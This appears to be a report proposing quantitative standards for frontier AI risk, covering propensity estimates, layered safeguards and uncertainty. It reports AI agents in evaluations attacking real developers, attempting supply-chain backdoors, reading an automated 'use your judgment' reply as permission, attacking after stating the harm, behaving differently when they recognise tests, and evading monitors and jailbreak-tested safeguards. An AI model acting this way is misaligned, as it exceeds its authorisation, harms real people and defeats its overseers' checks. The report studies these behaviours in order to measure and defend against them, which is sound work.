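Estimating propensity requires a written rule for which actions count. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI models, discovered that AI agents assigned to break into a simulated network in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organizations. OpenAI, which makes one of the models involved, points out that AISI meant to authorize attacks on that network only, but gave the agents internet access without telling them explicitly how they could use it. Deceiving a real software developer clearly counts, but looking one up online is less clear, and two graders might classify it differently without a written rule.

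The unit counted matters just as much. In the simulated markets of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI models ran competing businesses and emailed each other. An agent-run is one model running one business in one simulation. Graders classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, but such emails appeared in 59 of 79 agent-runs (75%) and in all 20 simulations. A developer could truthfully report a rate of 12.6%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether it counted emails, agent-runs or simulations.

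Comparing models per run and per hour can also give different results. In a later AISI hacking exercise, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If each model took an unwanted action in 10% of its runs (an invented figure), they would look equally safe per run, but the newer model's hourly rate would be almost three times as high, at roughly 0.65% against 0.23%. The hourly rate may also change during a run, since agents are probably more likely to try forbidden methods once the permitted ones have failed.

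### What clean runs can establish

Suppose a model completes n independent runs without taking the unwanted action. If its true rate is p per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without an event, the upper bound on the event rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 events in a million uses. A developer would need about 3 million such runs to support a claim of less than one event in a million uses.

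The 0.3% bound after 1,000 apparently clean runs assumes that graders notice every event. In the commerce study, the researchers repeated the grading with AI judges from two other model families, which agreed with the original judge on at least 93% of the labels. But all three judges missed cases that human graders caught. If graders catch only 60% of events (another invented figure), the bound rises to 0.5%.

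It also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario rarely are. If a developer runs 100 scenarios ten times each, and the ten runs of each scenario always turn out the same way, the 1,000 runs contain only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3%.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) deals with this by treating the scenario as the unit. It draws 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, keeps both runs of each scenario together, and recalculates the rate. It does this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The intervals were wide for several models. The method doesn't work for a model with no violations, because every redraw will also have none. The analyst can instead use 3/n as the upper bound, where n is the number of scenarios, which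 gives 7.5% for 40 scenarios without violations.

### The AISI incident as a test case

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contains enough counts to attempt an estimate. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations for cybersecurity work. The other two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5 runs. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, and assume that runs are independent.

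| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with such actions | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All models | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled 8.2% is not very useful, because it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The separate intervals are better but still too narrow, because some runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one long chain of activity by a single agent.

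The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) objects to treating 17 and 2 as comparable rates, since AISI hasn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Dividing each count by the number of runs doesn't fully solve this problem, because in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and a model with more of those runs would look worse.

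A rate calculated from this evaluation is also subject to a selection effect, because people chose the evaluation after something went wrong in it. A rate across all of AISI's evaluations could be far lower. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts.

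### The same situations for each model

AISI could make a fairer comparison in simulation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios that draw on the recent incidents. In each one, the model has a hard hacking task, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Other language models simulate everything the tested model sees, so nothing it does reaches a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns and OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off.

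Researchers counted how often models carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios.

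The 23-point gap between the first two models is probably real. If the 29.2% comes from 90 scenarios with five runs each, its margin of error is about 4 percentage points when all 450 runs are independent, and about 9 points when the five runs of a scenario always agree. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error under either assumption.

The absolute rate is much less informative about ordinary use. The researchers told the language model that wrote the scenarios which situations were likely to produce the behavior, so 29.2% is the rate in situations designed to provoke it. Even for those situations, it may be too low, because some runs reached the turn limit while an attack was still under way.

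Small changes to a scenario had large effects. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had attacked most often in early tests, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The rate might well have been different if a supervisor had answered "no".

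OpenAI reported the opposite ranking, finding GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across its own alignment evaluations. Both results could be correct, because the two organizations tested different situations. A standard should therefore accept a claim that one model is safer than another only if the claim includes a description of the situations tested.

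### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, can bias a propensity estimate in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in real use if it recognizes that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it concludes that its targets are simulated and so treats the harm as unreal.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), which replayed the July incident in simulation, reports signs of both. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. In the original incident, Mythos 5 was targeting real people, but it stated that they were simulated and continued. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust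 the results.

The effect on a measured rate is a weighted average. If a model recognizes a share a of its test runs, and acts at rate r₁ in those runs and r₂ in the others, then:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose a model recognizes 40% of test runs as tests, and takes the unwanted action in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. The measured rate is 6.4%, but if real use never looks like a test, 10% is a better estimate of the rate in real use. If the two rates are swapped, the measured rate is 4.6% and the better estimate is 1%. Recognition also weakens the evidence from clean runs, in which the model doesn't take the unwanted action. If the model recognizes 700 of 1,000 clean runs as tests, an analyst who trusts only the other 300 has an upper bound on the rate of 1% instead of 0.3%.

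This correction is only approximate. A model may recognize a test without stating so in its reasoning, and the runs in which it recognizes the test may differ from the others in difficulty or other ways. Some models also state during real use that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has identified the simulation. A standard could forbid analysts from discounting bad behavior because of evaluation awareness, but require them to discount good behavior for that reason.

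The researchers also used the replays to test whether analysts can rely on asking a model what it would do. When a long task outgrows the text a model can handle at once, software replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16. After they added a further section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where they had said that an attack would harm real people. A model's answers about its own conduct are therefore poor evidence of low propensity.

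### From observed behavior to rarer behavior

Most of the actions that worry developers are too rare to appear in a few hundred runs. One way to estimate their rate is to multiply, as in an event tree, the chance that a run reaches a dangerous decision point by the chance that the model takes the action once there.

Anthropic measured the second factor for the July incident. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This is much higher than the 21% of runs in AISI's original exercise because every replay starts at the dangerous moment. If one run in 10,000 reached such a point in real use (an invented figure), the model would begin an attack in 83 runs per million. Estimating how often real runs reach such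 a point requires data on how people use the system, because replays can't measure it.

Importance sampling is a second method. Researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change by giving each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

An answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the original model and 1 in 100 under the altered one gets a weight of 0.001. If 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful and all have that weight, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. Researchers can get this estimate from a few hundred samples instead of tens of thousands.

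*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares estimates from 500 weighted samples with a reference from 10,000 ordinary ones. The advantage over ordinary sampling was greatest where the bad answers were rarest. But stronger steering can move the altered model so far from the original that the weights become unreliable. In one part of the study, the researchers estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination on 20 leading questions for each. Answering such questions is very different from acting as an agent that makes thousands of choices over two days, so a standard should require anyone who uses the method on agents to validate it on agents first.

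### Automated audits and records of real use

In an automated behavioral audit, one AI model simulates the environment and sometimes the user, and another grades the tested model's conduct. AISI used the audit tool Petri in both of its studies. Automation makes it practical to audit a model in hundreds of situations, but many audits search for bad behavior rather than sample situations representatively. Anthropic (2026) describes its summer 2026 simulations, which covered models from six developers, as an active search for substantial misalignment under controlled conditions. Such a search can show that a behavior exists, but the share of attempts that produce it depends on how hard the auditor tried to elicit it.

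Audits work better for comparing versions. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage of safety research at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, though it had tested few scenarios and couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness affected the results. Later that year, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A developer who keeps the scenarios fixed and out of training can learn whether a new version has improved, but neither result gives a rate for real use.

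Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial situations and can reveal behavior that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviors appeared only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review that preceded wider deployment inside the company. A review that short cannot easily reproduce long runs on a live network.

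Choosing the denominator is difficult here too. After Anthropic's models breached outside organizations during cyber evaluations, the company scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. All four happened in evaluations from one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The relevant denominator is therefore the number of transcripts in which a model had a similar opportunity. This could be far smaller than 9.2 million, in which case the rate would be far higher than the one in 2.3 million obtained by counting every flagged transcript.

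Reviewers may also miss events. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged the behavior in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. For the AISI incident, Anthropic claims its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Developers can measure how often a monitor misses events by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many it catches. The catch rate affects both the propensity estimate and the monitor's value as a safeguard.

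### Whether propensity can carry a number

The argument for expressing propensity as a number is that analysts can measure how context affects a model's behavior. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that conflicts and threats in a model's environment increased unsanctioned behavior, which agrees with earlier work. If analysts know the rate of such behavior in each kind of situation and how common each kind is, they can multiply the two and add up the results to get an overall rate.

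Suppose agents complete a million runs a year, of which 1,000 combine a hard task, open internet access and vague instructions. If the model takes an unwanted action in 30% of those, that happens in 300 runs. If the only evidence about the other 999,000 runs is 1,000 test runs without an unwanted action, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate allows almost 3,000 more. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from ordinary runs, where no one has seen anything go wrong.

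Propensity is hard to estimate because analysts can't list every situation and action in advance, a problem that Jackson and colleagues attribute to the open-ended environments in which AI systems operate. AISI built its September scenarios from known incidents and described finding failures without a precedent as an urgent and open question. OpenAI acknowledged in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A new model may also behave differently from the one tested, so analysts can't simply apply the 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

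The evidence supports using numbers for a limited set of claims. Rates can show that a behavior is common in a stated set of situations, or that one model does it more than another in the same situations. They are much weaker support for a claim that a dangerous action is extremely rare in use. A standard should forbid a numerical propensity for real use in any of these cases:

- The analyst hasn't defined the action or the situations, or has tested only situations that someone chose to provoke or avoid the behavior.
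- The model recognized most of the clean runs as tests.
- The decision depends on a rate lower than the evidence can bound.
- The developer has changed the model and hasn't repeated the tests.

The analyst would then have to make a bounding assumption. The simplest is that the AI system takes the unwanted action every time it has the opportunity. If it has 1,000 opportunities a year and safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the risk model contains ten events a year. This assumption will greatly overstate the risk from a well-behaved system, which gives its developer a reason to pay for better evidence. It doesn't cover actions that nobody listed, so the analyst still has to report the possibility of such actions as a gap.

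The requirements below are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them. Their numerical limits are invented, except for the 3/n bound. Each category includes the requirements of the previous one, except in the last row, where the higher category's requirement replaces the lower one's.

| Subject | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Define the action and the limits of authorization in writing before testing | Have two graders apply the definition separately and report disagreements | Have an outside team check the definition against borderline cases |
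| Situations | Describe the test situations and how testers chose them | Sample situations from intended use, and report provoked situations separately | Weight each kind of situation by its measured frequency in use |
| Unit | Report the number of events and runs, and the length of the runs | Give rates per run and per hour | Test whether the hourly rate rises in long or failing runs |
| No observed events | Report 3/n as the upper bound, never zero | Count scenarios instead of repeated runs, and correct for events that graders miss | Show that the corrected bound is below any rate that would change the decision |
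| Evaluation awareness | Report how often the model states that it is in a test | Give separate rates for those runs and the others, and use the higher one for upper bounds | Look for unstated awareness, and repeat the tests in more realistic settings |
| Rarer behavior | Label any figure below the observed range as a guess | Estimate the decision point and the action separately, down to a tenth of the lowest observed rate | Validate the method against ordinary sampling on tasks of the same kind |
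| Real use | Report known incidents | Search usage records, and plant known cases to measure detection | Compare predicted with observed rates and explain the differences |
| Number in the risk model | **Forbidden for real use.** Assume the action occurs at every opportunity | Allow an upper bound if none of the four prohibitions applies. Otherwise assume the action occurs at every opportunity | Allow a mean and a range under the same conditions. Otherwise assume the action occurs at every opportunity |

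## Requirements for safeguard effectiveness

The AI model in the extortion example adds $8 million of damage a year if nothing stops criminals from using it. If safeguards fail against 10% of them, and the other 90% do no better than they would without AI, the added damage falls to $800,000 a year. A developer could make almost any AI model look acceptable by assuming a low enough failure rate, so a standard has to specify what evidence the developer needs for the rate it assumes.

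### How a protective system earns credit

In a nuclear PRA, how much a protective system lowers the estimated risk depends on the failure probability that analysts assign to it. As the reactor example showed, a second pump lowers the estimate much less if it shares a power supply with the first. Analysts also include human error. Suppose a plant has only one pump, and the operator who has to start it by hand is too late in one accident out of 20 (an invented figure). With the pump's own 1% failure rate, cooling then fails in about 6% of accidents, mostly because of the operator.

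AI analysts need the same information about each safeguard. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) distinguishes safeguards that block harmful behavior, those that keep attackers out of the system, and those that keep the others effective over time. The paper doesn't cover theft of the model's weights, which the illustrative table below adds.

| Safeguard | What counts as failure | Main dependencies | Human actions |
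|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The AI model gives useful help with a harmful request | The model's training, which users may be able to alter | None during the request |
| Classifiers | A harmful request or answer gets through | Similar training data or models in other layers | Reviewing uncertain cases |
| Account checks | A banned or ineligible person gets access | Classifiers that flag the account | Checking identities and deciding on bans |
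| Monitoring | Nobody notices the misuse in time | Complete logs and working classifiers | Reading alerts and acting on them |
| Security of the weights | Someone copies the weights | Staff access and shared computer systems | Following security rules and responding to intrusions |

A monitor stops an attack only if staff act on its alert in time. If it flags 90% of attacks and staff act in time on 80% of the alerts, the developer stops only 72% of attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters on actions that AI agents might take, and one filter referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to human review. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as catches, and Yang had no data on what reviewers would have done. A standard should count an alert as a stopped attack only if there is evidence that somebody acts on it.

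### Common-cause failure

Suppose criminals have to get past two layers of safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together 1% of the time, and the added damage is $80,000 a year. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a shared weakness that defeats both:

- **Shared failures:** 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- **Separate failures that coincide:** (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0064
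- **Both layers fail:** 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264, or about 2.6%

The added damage is then about $210,000. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here 0.2, the beta factor.

Layering safeguards is less effective when they fail in the same cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail at once in one of every 10 billion cases. But if a fifth of each technique's failures are common to all ten, they all fail at once 2% of the time, more often than the single technique.

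Yang's results show that the effectiveness of a set of safeguards depends heavily on which layers are combined. Two filters built on language models each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, whereas independent filters would have missed 1.1%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself, but only 1.3% when combined with one of the language-model filters. In the extortion example, these joint miss rates would mean over $400,000 of added damage with the two language-model filters and about $100,000 with the mixed pair. Adding rules lowered the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the rest of the stack had missed.

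Using different kinds of safeguards may not be enough against an attacker who adjusts to them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran automated attacks on seven safeguards around two small, older AI models and couldn't show that any pair failed independently. Part of the reason is that some harmful requests are more likely to succeed than others whatever the defense. Two different attacks on an unprotected model tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Estimates based on combining results from individual layers understated the whole stack's failures in every comparison precise enough to tell.

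Neither study gives a beta factor that a frontier AI developer could copy, so developers would have to test their own safeguard stacks. The attackers in Yang's study didn't adapt, and the models in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study were far from the frontier.

The same problem arises when safeguards are meant to stop an AI system's own unwanted actions. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that an AI agent might find one strategy that fools all the models monitoring it. The paper suggests listing the possible causes of correlated failure and arguing that each is unlikely. This is useful, but analysts can't list causes they haven't thought of, so they should still assume that some failures are shared.

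### Miss rates on a fixed test set

Developers can measure miss rates with few resources and repeat the test after every change, but the result depends heavily on the test set. Yang's rules missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in one collection, where the rules' developers had already added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. In a collection from areas the rules didn't target, the rules missed 52.9%.

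A fixed test set also omits attackers who adapt to the safeguard. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's detectors scored 0.93 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it blocked none of the prompts from an attacker that took the detector into account.

Analysts can't use a miss rate per request as the probability that safeguards fail against an attack without first converting it. If a safeguard stack misses 1% of harmful requests and a criminal group can make 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. If one success is enough, the expected added damage is about $5 million, instead of the $80,000 implied by a 1% chance. This calculation is simplified, because real tries are not independent and the developer may ban the group before it makes 100.

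A safeguard with a low miss rate can also refuse more harmless requests than the developer will accept. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they had predicted from the separate layers. A company would probably loosen such a stack before release, so it should get credit only for the settings customers will use.

### Expert hours

Another common measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two AI models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the expert needed ten minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. Despite this progress, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In 2026 it needed six hours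 to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Hours are not a probability. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way of converting them, using a hypothetical developer and attackers who are novices:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p is the chance that an attack succeeds after a given time, with safeguards (p_post) or without them (p_pre). The attacker needs answers to r harmful requests and makes Q requests a day. E(r) is the extra time the attacker spends evading safeguards. For example, a group that needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day might have a 10% chance of success after 30 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes 20 more days, the group reaches that 10% chance after 50 days.

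Analysts then estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying. If safeguards add 20 days to a 30-day effort, and half of the groups that would work for 30 days give up before day 50, the safeguards stop half of those groups. The extra 20 days would barely affect a group prepared to spend a year. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think analysts can choose pessimistic assumptions.

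Account bans are also measured separately. Testers keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever the developer would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that testers can't use. This makes the main test's results less erratic, and the developer can reuse the second team's result until the identity checks change.

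Expert hours don't measure the effort the next attacker will need. In AISI's ten-minute test, the weakness was already public. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to search the internet and black markets for known methods, as criminals would. Automation could also make the measure obsolete. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an analyst now has to consider computing costs as well as human time.

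### Coverage of deployment routes

Test results for one product may not apply to another version of the same model. For one model, AISI needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests, but only ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. AISI also warns that services that let customers fine-tune a model, or use it without some of the safeguards, can create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

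In its system card *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model with more computation per answer. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the difference could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. That seems reasonable, but a reviewer would need to see the reasons for each judgment.

Gaps in coverage can easily matter more than the quality of the safeguards. Suppose 90% of criminals face the two layers that fail together 2.6% of the time, and 10% use a route with no safeguards. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.026 + 0.1, or about 12%, and the added damage is almost $1 million. If criminals can choose their route and learn which one is unprotected, the damage could approach the full $8 million.

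### Adaptive attackers and time to respond

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layers of safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but work well together. It also warns that layering is unlikely to be enough on its own, because it focuses on preventing accidents. Criminals, by contrast, look for the layer that fails. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the best safeguard cut one automated attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time. A failure rate therefore means little unless the analyst states which attackers it applies to.

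Safeguards also weaken after release, as many more people look for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because each attack requires a long effort. They conclude that a developer who corrects the problem within one month can keep the risk acceptable.

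That month begins when the developer identifies the problem. If a jailbreak circulates for two months before the developer notices, the full three months will have passed by the time it is fixed. Faster crimes leave less time for a fix, and Clymer and colleagues treat them as an open question. In the extortion example, a month without working safeguards would cost up to $670,000, more than three times the yearly damage that gets past the two partly dependent layers.

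The analyst should not restore credit for a repaired safeguard until someone has retested it and found that it works. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI defeated them, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify how effective the final version was.

### Stolen and open weights

Theft of the weights is the most serious common cause, because the thief can run the AI model without any of the developer's other safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds commitments on weight security in 11 of the 12 company policies it reviews. These commitments don't give analysts a probability of theft, though, and even a small probability can account for most of the expected damage. If there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) that criminals have a stolen copy for the whole year, theft adds $400,000 of expected damage, about twice as much as the two layers let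 through.

Security tests can't easily show that a model's weights are unlikely to be stolen. If a team of professional hackers tries once to steal them and fails, the 95% confidence upper bound on its chance of success is still 95%. After ten independent failures, the bound is 26%. Analysts will probably have to combine such tests with expert judgment about how often capable thieves would try.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can get them without theft. Users can cheaply remove refusals and switch off other safeguards, and the developer can't repair copies it doesn't host. Refusals, classifiers, account checks and monitoring should therefore earn no credit, so the full $8 million stays in the risk model. Removing dangerous material from the training data may be an exception. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight protein models, but that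 fine-tuning might undo it.

Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If criminals can switch to an equally capable open model after six months, perfect safeguards on the closed model prevent only about $4 million of the first year's $8 million in harm. The delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare.

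### An illustrative set of requirements

No standards body has adopted the rules below, which give more credit for better evidence about how layers fail together. At Category I, the analyst counts only the strongest layer, because two layers that don't interfere with each other can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, the added damage is $800,000. The Category II default assumes that half of each layer's failures are shared, roughly as with Yang's two language models, which reduces the figure to $420,000. Each category keeps the requirements of those to its left, except that its rule for combining layers replaces theirs.

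| Subject | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to credit | **No credit for untested safeguards** | No credit for routes or types of request outside the tests | Have an outside team repeat the tests that matter most |
| Failure rate | Convert misses per request into failures per attack, and use the upper end of the range | Use testers who know the safeguards and match the attackers' skill, time and tools | Support the conversion from testing time to risk with data on attackers' persistence |
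| Combining layers | Credit only the strongest layer | Assume half of failures are shared, unless tests support another figure | Attack the complete stack and use the measured result |
| Human actions | No credit for alerts | Credit only the share of planted cases that staff stop in time | Include unannounced tests at night and in busy periods |
| Coverage | List every route, and assume full added harm on unprotected ones | Allow for attackers moving to the weakest route | Check the assumed movement against records of misuse |
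| Response | Assume that a new jailbreak works until the next scheduled test | Count the time to notice, repair and retest | Simulate a sudden failure of all safeguards |
| Security of the weights | Assume that theft defeats every other safeguard, and give reasons for its yearly probability | Support the probability with security tests and several expert estimates | Repeat the tests independently, including with help from an insider |
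| Open weights | No credit for refusals, classifiers, account checks or monitoring | Credit data filtering only if it survives fine-tuning | Have an outside team try to restore the missing abilities with the attackers' full budget |

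## Requirements for stating uncertainty

The extortion example has so far used a single number for each quantity. With AI and without safeguards, criminals make 600 attempts a year, succeed 9 times and cause $18 million in damage. Nobody could know the inputs that precisely, and a regulator who sees only the $18 million figure can't tell whether $100 million would surprise the analysts.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

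Even a perfect risk model couldn't predict next year's damage exactly. If the true average is 9 successes a year and attacks succeed independently, the count will be between 4 and 15 in about 96% of years. Engineers call this randomness aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about whether the average is 9 is epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. The NRC's main guidance on the subject is NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). It divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds and gives a different treatment for each.

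Parameter uncertainty is doubt about input values. The example uses 30% for how often AI-assisted criminals take over an administrator's account, but the true figure might be 20% or 45%. Under NUREG-1855, analysts give each important input a probability distribution and run the calculation many times, drawing new values each time (a Monte Carlo simulation). This produces a distribution for the risk, and analysts usually compare its mean with the limit.

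Model uncertainty is doubt about the structure of the risk model, where several approaches are reasonable and none is clearly more correct. For instance, analysts may disagree about whether success at hacking exercises is good evidence about real attacks. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to list such assumptions, identify those relevant to the decision, and recalculate with credible alternatives. An assumption is "key" if replacing it with an alternative could change the decision.

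Analysts don't need to consider the alternatives if they use a consensus model, meaning one that has a published, peer-reviewed basis and wide adoption among the relevant experts. If two candidate models give clearly different results, neither qualifies. AI analysts have few candidates. An AI committee could still copy the generic list of sources of model uncertainty in EPRI's guidance complementing NUREG-1855.

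Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the risk model leaves out. Some gaps are known. The extortion scenario, for example, leaves out attackers who plant instructions for a company's AI assistant. Analysts who don't model a known gap can use a bounding estimate to show that it is too small to matter. No analysis can cover gaps that nobody has thought of, so for those the NRC relies on safety margins, layers of protection and monitoring.

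Under the NRC guidance, a pessimistic estimate counts as bounding only if it bounds both the frequency and the damage. Suppose analysts can show that attacks through AI assistants will happen at most 3 times a year, with a worst credible loss of $10 million each (both figures are invented). The bounding estimate is $30 million a year. If they instead use the average loss of $2 million, they get $6 million, which is only a conservative estimate because it doesn't bound the damage. An outcome is "credible" if relevant experts find it believable on a sound technical basis. That test will be harder to apply to AI, where experts disagree about which outcomes are believable.

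### Why the mean exceeds the best guess

When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Suppose the 95th percentile is ten times the median. The spread of the logarithm, σ, and the ratio of the mean to the median are then:

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

mean / median = exp(σ²/2) = 2.7

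The mean is higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. Here the mean falls at the 76th percentile, which is typical. Drouin and colleagues cite an NRC policy paper that puts the means in most PRAs between the 70th and 80th percentiles.

The most likely value is much lower than the median or the mean, at 0.14 times the median. If the median chance of a step succeeding is 1 in 1,000, the most likely value is about 1 in 7,100 and the mean is about 1 in 375. An analyst could call any of the three a "best guess", although the largest is 19 times the smallest.

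The SaferAI method in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper treats an expert's best guess as the most likely value. For quantities such as the number of attempts, it fits a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the distribution runs from 300 to 1,500 attempts a year and 600 is the most likely value, the mean is 700. Using the mean instead of the most likely value raises the estimate of expected damage from $18 million to $21 million.

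### When several steps share the same uncertainty

Suppose that two steps in an attack depend on the same AI ability, and that both have the same unknown probability X. Its median is 1 in 1,000 and its 95th percentile is 1 in 100. An analyst who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies the means and gets about 7 in a million for completing both steps. But if X is high for one step, it is also high for the other, so the analyst needs the mean of X²:

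mean of X² / (mean of X)² = exp(σ²) = 7.1

The correct answer is about 50 in a million, seven times higher. The ratio is smaller when the probabilities are large, since X can't exceed 1.

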